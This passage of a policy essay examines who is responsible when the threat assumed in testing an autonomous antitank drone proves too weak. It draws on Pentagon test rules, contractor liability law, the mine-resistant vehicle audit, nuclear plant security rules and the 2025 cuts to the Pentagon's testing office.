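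For similar reasons, the U.S. Army in 1986 wanted everyone to work from the same approved intelligence. It allowed exceptions, but its intelligence staff had to approve them, and any analysis that used one had to note conspicuously that it contained a "threat excursion."

The opposing argument is that a lack of intelligence about a threat is poor evidence that the threat does not exist, especially for counter-AI, because its development leaves few signs. Validators may also have nothing to validate because no one has asked an analyst to study the subject.

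Either principle gives a bad result when applied strictly to the drone, which has no counter-AI assessment. If testers use only validated threats, they put no covers on the tanks. The drone misses 3 percent of the tanks, and the testers report truthfully that it withstood every validated threat, although none of those threats was aimed at its camera. If testers may use anything, they might give a team a copy of the model and six months in a laboratory. The team finds a paint pattern that the drone almost never recognizes, and the army cancels the purchase. Yet an enemy that had only wreckage to study would have taken 60 days to find and fit a working cover, and at ten launches a day the drone would have hit about 580 tanks in that time.

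Much of the disagreement goes away if officials separate what they test from what they design for. With the invented prices used earlier, a drone designed to defeat plywood was worth buying only if the chance of the enemy using plywood was above about 74 percent. A trial with plywood costs far less, say $200,000. If the enemy uses good covers, about $54 million of the army's $60 million purchase is wasted. If the trial lets developers recover half of that loss by training the model on pictures of covers, it pays for itself when the chance of plywood is above about 0.7 percent. A trial can therefore be well worth running even when the attack is far too unlikely to design for. This makes the objection about cost much weaker against cheap unvalidated tests than against unvalidated requirements.

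It gets stronger as the list of attacks grows. Engineers could easily think of 100, and testing them all at $200,000 each would cost a third as much as the drones. Also, once a report shows that the drone missed 90 percent of covered tanks, officials will want the problem fixed, and an optional test may become a requirement that nobody approved.

Someone therefore has to choose which attacks to try, and that person should not be the program manager, who benefits from an easy test. Testers could ask an intelligence center whether the enemy has the means to make plywood covers, which doesn't require a forecast of whether he will use them. An analyst can answer that in an afternoon, and a yes is enough to meet the Army's old definition of a technologically feasible threat. The testers could then try the covers, label the result as an excursion, and report it separately from the validated threats.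 They could report the laboratory attack in the same way, stating that the result assumes the enemy has obtained the model.

The official who approves the drone would then see a miss rate of 3 percent against the validated threats and 90 percent against unvalidated covers that any tank crew could build. He might still send it to the front, and he would probably be right to do so if enemy tanks were already crossing the border.

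## Who answers when the bound proves too weak?

An official who sends the drone to the front knowing both miss rates makes a decision that others can later examine. If the test report had given only the 3 percent rate, nobody would have decided whether to accept the risk from plywood. After the drones missed nine tanks in ten, an inquiry would have to determine who had been responsible for considering plywood, and the written duties only partly settle that.

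### Analysts and validators

Analysts have to describe the threat honestly and keep the description current. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for American intelligence analysis, requires them to explain how uncertain a judgment is and to separate evidence from assumptions. An analyst who met those standards and was still wrong corrects the next edition, and the public rules don't appear to add any penalty. That is probably wise, because analysts who expected punishment for every missed threat would list every threat they could imagine, and the missile gap showed that inflated forecasts can do harm.

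In 2016 GAO found that the Department of Defense had no certification for some of the people who bring intelligence into weapon programs. The Air Force certified and trained its own, the Army offered optional training, and the Navy had no formal training. Since 2020 the department has made senior officials responsible for training and credentials in this work.

DIA's validators vouch only for how analysts reached a forecast, so a validator has erred only if he passed a report that ignored available evidence or broke the rules. He is not at fault if no agency had evidence about plywood.

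### Program managers and the officials above them

The program manager must disclose more. His acquisition strategy must describe the threat and include "residual risk to inform stakeholders," but the Department of Defense doesn't tell him to include an estimate of how likely the enemy is to exceed the bound. Under the department's test instruction, he must also keep a list of the weapon's known deficiencies and vulnerabilities and tell the test working group about new risks as close to real time as possible. He and the testers must agree on triggers for reevaluating the weapon in service, such as the passage of time or a substantial change in the operating environment.

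If the enemy uses something outside the assessment, the manager has still met the requirement. He has probably left the job by then, too. A manager who takes over the drone program in 2027 and stays four years leaves in 2031, two years before the first unit receives a drone.

The milestone decision authority comes closest to answering for the result. In 2016 GAO described this official as having overall responsibility for a program and being accountable for reporting its cost, schedule and performance. By law, a major program can't enter full-rate production until operational tests are complete and DOT&E has reported on them to Congress, but the official can approve a weapon that did badly in those tests. Congress also watches cost more closely than threat. A breached CIP leads only to an internal board meeting, but since the 1980s the Nunn-McCurdy Act has made the department notify Congress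 when a major program's unit cost grows past set limits, and severe growth ends the program unless the secretary of defense certifies that it should continue.

The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers, used to approve many of the most important requirements, along with the threats they assumed. In the August 2025 reform, the secretary told it to stop validating the services' requirements as far as the law allows. The services are now more responsible for a requirement that assumes too weak an enemy. Under the 2020 instruction, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs must still review CIP breaches, but he only recommends a response to the requirement's sponsor.

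### Testers and commanders

Test agencies must state each test's limitations and how they are likely to affect the evaluation. For programs on its list, DOT&E approves the test plans and sends its own report to the secretary, the milestone decision authority and Congress. The Department of Defense also expects it to review new threat assessments for their effect on operational tests. If the VOLT report mentions plywood and the trial omits it, DOT&E has approved a plan with an obvious omission, but if the report doesn't mention plywood, DOT&E has done what the rules ask.

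A drone bought as an urgent purchase might never be tested against new threats after it is fielded. Follow-on operational tests are the usual way to do this, but the Department of Defense exempts urgent purchases from them, along with programs in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast pathway for prototypes and rapid fielding. The general duty to reevaluate survivability would still apply.

Commanders face the quickest consequences. Under Directive 3000.09, anyone who orders the use of an autonomous weapon must do so with appropriate care and within the law of war. A general who handles a weapon badly can lose his command within days, without a trial. But he had less influence over the bound than anyone else in the chain, and how much care he can take depends on what the testers told him. If they report only that the drone withstood every validated threat, he has no particular reason to keep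 other antitank weapons in reserve.

### Does anyone own the risk?

The milestone decision authority bears some responsibility if the enemy exceeds the bound, because it chooses to field the weapon with whatever risk remains. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials. But the general acquisition and test rules don't clearly require anyone to estimate the chance that the enemy will exceed the bound, write it down and sign for it.

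The Pentagon requires an official to formally accept the risk of accidents. Its system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires programs to rate each hazard by probability and severity. Suppose a drone has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding in its launcher and killing the crew. An official above the program manager has to accept that risk, after a representative of the users has agreed. Now suppose there is a one-in-three chance that the enemy will use plywood and the drone will miss nine tanks in ten. Far more soldiers could die, but the standard covers mishaps, not enemy action, so it doesn't require anyone to sign for that risk.

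The two risks are treated differently because engineers can measure how often a fuze fails, and the fuze's success doesn't change that rate. An enemy is more likely to disguise its tanks with plywood if the drone works well, so any estimate of that chance would be uncertain, and officials might sign a number that meant little. But an official could accept the risk without a precise number by writing, "We have not tried the drone against covers that change a tank's outline, and I accept that." The Defense Science Board proposed a similar formal acceptance of risk for new threats.

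### The contractor's duty to warn

In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that he had been unable to get out because the escape hatch opened outward, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded $725,000 against the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that a military contractor is not liable under state law for a design defect if three conditions hold:

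1. The United States approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the United States did not.

The majority reasoned that choosing a military design means trading safety against combat performance, and that the law leaves such choices to the government. If contractors had to pay damages for those choices, they would pass the cost back to the government in higher prices. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that contractors had lobbied Congress for this kind of protection and failed to get it.

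The first condition may be harder to satisfy for a machine-learning model than for a hatch. The majority wanted to be sure that a government officer had considered the feature in question. If the drone's specification requires only that it recognize 95 percent of tanks, and the company chose the training images and the model's design, a court might find that no official considered the feature that failed. The defense is also weaker for standard products, such as the majority's example of a helicopter that the government orders by model number without caring which way the hatch opens.

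The third condition matters most for an adversary bound. Suppose an engineer at the company finds that a lamp flashing at a certain rate makes the model mistake a friendly truck for a tank. The drone's threat entry doesn't list such lamps among the enemy's equipment. The company's managers might decide not to tell the government because the attack lies outside the bound, the drone meets its specification, and the government never asked about such attacks. Two years later, an enemy patrol shines such a lamp on an American truck, and the drone kills the driver. If his family sues, the company could lose its defense because it didn't disclose the flaw. The condition depends on what the company and the government each knew, not on what the threat report covered.

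The majority said it added this condition because a manufacturer would otherwise have an incentive to stay quiet. A warning might disrupt the contract, while silence would carry no liability. The condition is one of the few rules in this area that give anyone a reason to report a weakness even when analysts don't expect an enemy to use it.

The third condition requires the company to warn the government of dangers it knows about. Lower courts have generally asked what the company knew, not what it should have found out, so a company that never attacks its own model has nothing to report. The government can correct this in the contract by requiring the company to attack the model and hand over everything it finds. Once the company has warned the government, it has met the third condition even if officials ignore the warning.

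The case also has to fit product liability law. The truck driver's family would have a fairly ordinary claim, but the family of a soldier killed by a tank the drone missed would have a much harder one, because the company could argue that enemy fire was the real cause.

The government's own remedies come mostly from the contract. After it accepts equipment, it can usually revoke that acceptance only for hidden defects, fraud, or gross mistakes that amount to fraud. A drone that recognizes bare tanks as promised probably has no defect in that sense. A company that lied about its test results, however, could owe triple damages under the False Claims Act.

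### Suing the government

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for many kinds of negligence, but soldiers can rarely use it because the Supreme Court, in *Feres v. United States* (1950), barred claims for injuries from activity "incident to service." The Court rejected, for example, the claim of a soldier in whom Army surgeons had left a towel. Congress has since created an administrative process for medical malpractice claims, but it has not made a similar exception for claims over weapons or threat assessments.

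A civilian who sued would face other barriers. The Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims about a "discretionary function," even when an official abused his discretion. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the Court explained that this exclusion protects judgments grounded in policy but not failure to follow a mandatory rule. Choosing which camouflage to test on a limited budget seems protected, but leaving data poisoning out of a test after the manual has required it might not be. The act also excludes claims that arise from wartime combatant activities and claims that arise in a foreign country, which together cover most of the places where an armed drone is likely to fail.

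If the company meets the *Boyle* conditions, an injured soldier cannot recover damages from the company or the government. He still receives medical care and disability benefits without having to prove fault. There is a reasonable case for keeping judges out of these decisions, since they would have to second-guess secret forecasts in hindsight. But it means courts rarely examine an adversary bound, leaving most of that work to auditors, inspectors general and Congress.

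### The mine-resistant vehicles

The fullest public example is the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), an audit of how the Marine Corps handled a request for vehicles that could survive mines and roadside bombs in Iraq.

The threat was already known. Mines had caused 70 percent of American vehicle losses in Vietnam and 60 percent in Somalia. In 1994 an Army report on Somalia found that the Humvee, the standard light military vehicle, remained a death trap if it struck an antitank mine, even with an armor kit. The kits protected against less than 12 pounds of explosive, and nearly two thirds of antivehicle mines contained more. Rhodesia and South Africa had developed vehicles with V-shaped hulls that deflect a blast from below, which cut mine injuries by as much as 70 percent and nearly eliminated deaths. In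 May 2001 the Army nevertheless ended an effort to buy a few more mine-protected vehicles. Shortly before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it warned its commanders to expect remote-controlled roadside bombs there.

On February 17, 2005, Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik, deputy commander of the Marine force in western Iraq, signed an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles. Marine buyers had seen a draft of the request and had already found nine potential suppliers. They drew up a plan to begin fielding the vehicles by March 2006. Before they could buy in quantity, the Marine Corps Combat Development Command had to prepare a course of action for the corps's own requirements council to decide on.

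It never did so. In June 2005 the commandant of the Marine Corps, General Michael Hagee, ordered that armored Humvees replace all the others in Iraq, and the command's staff apparently treated this as the answer to the request. The general in charge of Marine forces in the Pacific replied that the corps needed more than armored Humvees. Hagee later told the auditors that he had never meant his order to stop the other request. The council heard three status briefings on the request, and the last, on August 8, 2005, reported no problems. The auditors found no record of further work on it until November 2006, when an information technology specialist closed the file.

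Lieutenant General James Mattis, who led the command at the time and later became secretary of defense, acknowledged receiving a paper with options. He told the auditors that he had directed work to continue and did not know why the staff never prepared the course of action.

In early 2005 most bombs struck vehicles from the side, and the armored Humvee withstood these fairly well. By the summer of 2006 insurgents had responded to the new armor by placing more mines underneath vehicles, where the Humvee's flat bottom offered poor protection. Hejlik told the auditors that he had signed the request because he expected the enemy to find a counter to the armored Humvee. He had, in effect, asked for a vehicle built to a bound on the future threat.

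In May and July 2006, commanders in Iraq submitted new requests for a total of 1,185 vehicles through a joint process that served all the services. The first contracts followed in November, eight months after the original plan would have put vehicles in the field. In May 2007 the secretary of defense made the vehicles the department's top acquisition priority. By July 2008 Congress had appropriated more than $22 billion for over 15,000 of them, according to GAO's *Rapid Acquisition of Mine Resistant Ambush Protected Vehicles* (2008). The inspector general's auditors reported that Marines were four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in one than in an armored Humvee.

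Franz Gayl, a civilian at Marine Corps headquarters, alleged in a January 2008 study that inaction had cost Marines their lives. The Associated Press published a leaked copy. A spokesman told DVIDS, a military news service, that the corps's leaders wanted an independent third party to resolve the matter because the allegations were so serious. After 68 interviews, the auditors concluded that the command had not followed the required process and that the whole department had entered Iraq without taking available steps against a known threat. They found no evidence of criminal negligence in the handling of the request.

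The auditors made two recommendations, both about how urgent requests are routed. Staff who received an urgent request that might concern other services should be able to send it to the regional commander and then to the Joint Staff. The Marine Corps had already changed its rules so that every urgent request would reach the council. The auditors did not recommend action against any individual. Doubts that arose during the audit led the Department of Defense Inspector General to examine how the Army had tested the Humvee against mines.

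Some of the decisions in 2005 are easy to defend, because armored Humvees were already in production and the few mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq kept breaking down. Hejlik later said that buying the Humvees had been right and that he had wanted the mine-resistant vehicles within two to five years, although his request gave them top priority and described the need as immediate. Letting the request lapse is much harder to defend. Nobody refused it, so nobody had to explain why. A rule requiring a named officer to accept or reject the request by a set date might have helped. Better intelligence would not have, because the warning had been available for a decade.

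### A written bound for nuclear plants

U.S. nuclear power plants have a written adversary bound that divides the duty of protection between two parties. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, calls it the design basis threat and publishes a version of it in federal regulation 10 CFR 73.1. The version adopted in 2007 describes attackers with military training who are willing to die, have help from an insider, and carry automatic weapons and explosives. It also includes vehicle bombs, on land and water, and cyber attacks. The NRC keeps the numbers secret, such as how many attackers a plant must be able to defeat.

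A second regulation, 10 CFR 50.13, limits the duty. A plant's owner doesn't have to design the plant to withstand attacks by "an enemy of the United States," whether a foreign government or anyone else. The rule dates from 1967, when an opponent of a planned reactor in Florida argued that the reactor should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba.

The operator therefore pays for guards and barriers that can defeat the design basis threat. The NRC tests them with mock attacks at least once every three years, and can fine a plant or shut it down. The government is mainly responsible for defending against stronger attackers. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the NRC also required operators to prepare to keep the fuel cool after a large fire or explosion, which offers some protection regardless of who causes it. An executive order of May 2025 told the NRC to revise its security rules,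 so the details may change.

People fight over where to set a written bound. In *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), GAO examined how the NRC had strengthened the design basis threat in 2003 and called the process generally logical. The NRC's threat analysts proposed changes based on what terrorists had shown they could do, and the final version had more attackers, more weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. But the analysts also collected comments from the nuclear industry, which objected to certain weapons, and then changed some of their recommendations. NRC officials said the changes came from further study of the intelligence. GAO did not find this untrue, but it concluded that the process created the appearance that the NRC had based changes on what the industry considered feasible to defend against rather than on the threat.

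GAO recommended that someone other than the threat analysts collect the industry's comments, and that the NRC's commissioners use explicit criteria to decide what to include. Both ideas would transfer easily to weapons. An intelligence center could write down what the enemy can do, and a separate official could then decide how much of that the drone must withstand and explain why. Readers could see where affordability had lowered the bound. The repeated mock attacks and the habit of preparing for failures beyond the bound would also transfer.

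The NRC's division of duty would not carry over to the Pentagon. It makes sense for 50.13 to excuse an electric company from defending against enemies of the United States, but the Pentagon buys the drone only because of those enemies. A plant attacked by a stronger force can also call on the police and the military, while a platoon whose drones have failed is already part of the military. And the NRC doesn't own the plants it regulates, whereas the Pentagon sets the bound, buys the weapon, tests it and sends it to war. A written division of duty between two Pentagon offices would therefore mean less than one between a regulator and a company. DOT&E, the closest thing the department had to a regulator, is now much smaller.

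### The cuts of 2025 and the new portfolio executives

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop any function that the law does not require. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Albon (2025), in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, cited unnamed sources who said the cuts were partly triggered by the office's plan to oversee tests of Golden Dome, the proposed national missile defense.

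GAO audited the results a year later. Authorized civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the oversight list from 265 programs to 173, according to audit figures quoted in a letter from Senator Warren's office to Hegseth (2026). That raised the office's load from about two programs per authorized civilian post to almost six. The order also ended the office's contractor support, and for about two months some staff could not access the central store of test data that a contractor managed. Remaining staff took on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both.

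GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) attributes the shorter list to several factors, so the staff cuts may not explain all of it. In its summary, GAO says the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's oversight capacity. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the auditors' warning that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls."

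Middle-tier programs, which are meant to move fast, get the least attention. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, but *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reported that its oversight list included only 15 of about 110 by February 2026. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require DOT&E to oversee these programs and classified ones. If a program is not on the list, DOT&E may never see what enemy its testers assumed.

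Outsiders can also see less now, because DOT&E had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026. Much of what the public knows about threat surrogates and TETRA comes from DOT&E's publications. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected and asked Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*).

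DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the same period differently. In it, acting director Carroll Quade writes that the office has kept its objectivity and independence. He wants to involve testers earlier and remove most of the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests, so that programs find problems while repairs are still cheap. That would help the drone's developers, who could add pictures of plywood to the training data long before a formal trial. It would also bring DOT&E's staff closer to the builders, when far fewer staff remain to resist pressure.

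Quade also writes about preparing to support the new portfolio acquisition executives. Hegseth announced in November 2025 that these executives would replace the program executive officers. Each executive runs a group of related programs, answers for the results, and has wide authority to trade performance against cost and time.

### Clearer responsibility or less oversight

Supporters of the cuts can point to the mine-resistant vehicles, which still arrived late after the request went through a working group, a command and a council. Each extra reviewer gives the others a reason to assume someone else is handling the problem. The military services also have their own test agencies, and in a war even a drone with an untested weakness may be better than no drone.

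The financial case is harder to judge. In the earlier example, plywood wasted about $54 million of a $60 million drone purchase. To justify $300 million a year on financial grounds alone, the lost oversight would have had to prevent between five and six such losses annually. That is plausible with 265 programs on the list, many far larger than the drone purchase. But Senator Warren's office complains that the department has never shown the analysis behind its savings estimate, and the value of the losses DOT&E prevented is just as hard to find.

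The case for clearer responsibility holds even if some posts are not restored. Congress took a partial step in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires the secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to perform its legal duties. In a December 2025 audit of test policy, GAO made 13 recommendations, including one to involve testers in acquisition strategies. The department fully agreed with seven but, according to the letter, had acted on none by August 2026.

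A portfolio executive is a natural choice to sign for the bound because he outranks the program managers, can move money to fix a weakness, and could house the permanent threat teams that the Defense Science Board proposed. But he also gains from a bound that is easy to meet, as the Missile Defense Agency did when it chose its own threats. If he alone decides what enemy the drone must face, responsibility will be clear, but the person responsible will have a motive to leave out the plywood.

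The remedy can be quick. The executive could sign one page listing the attackers the drone has faced in tests and the attacks he knows testers left out, and send copies to DOT&E, the intelligence center and the units that will use the drone. An intelligence analyst would have a week to add objections, and the drone could ship in the meantime. If plywood appeared a year later, investigators would know whether the executive had considered it, whether anyone had warned him, and whether he had passed the warning on.
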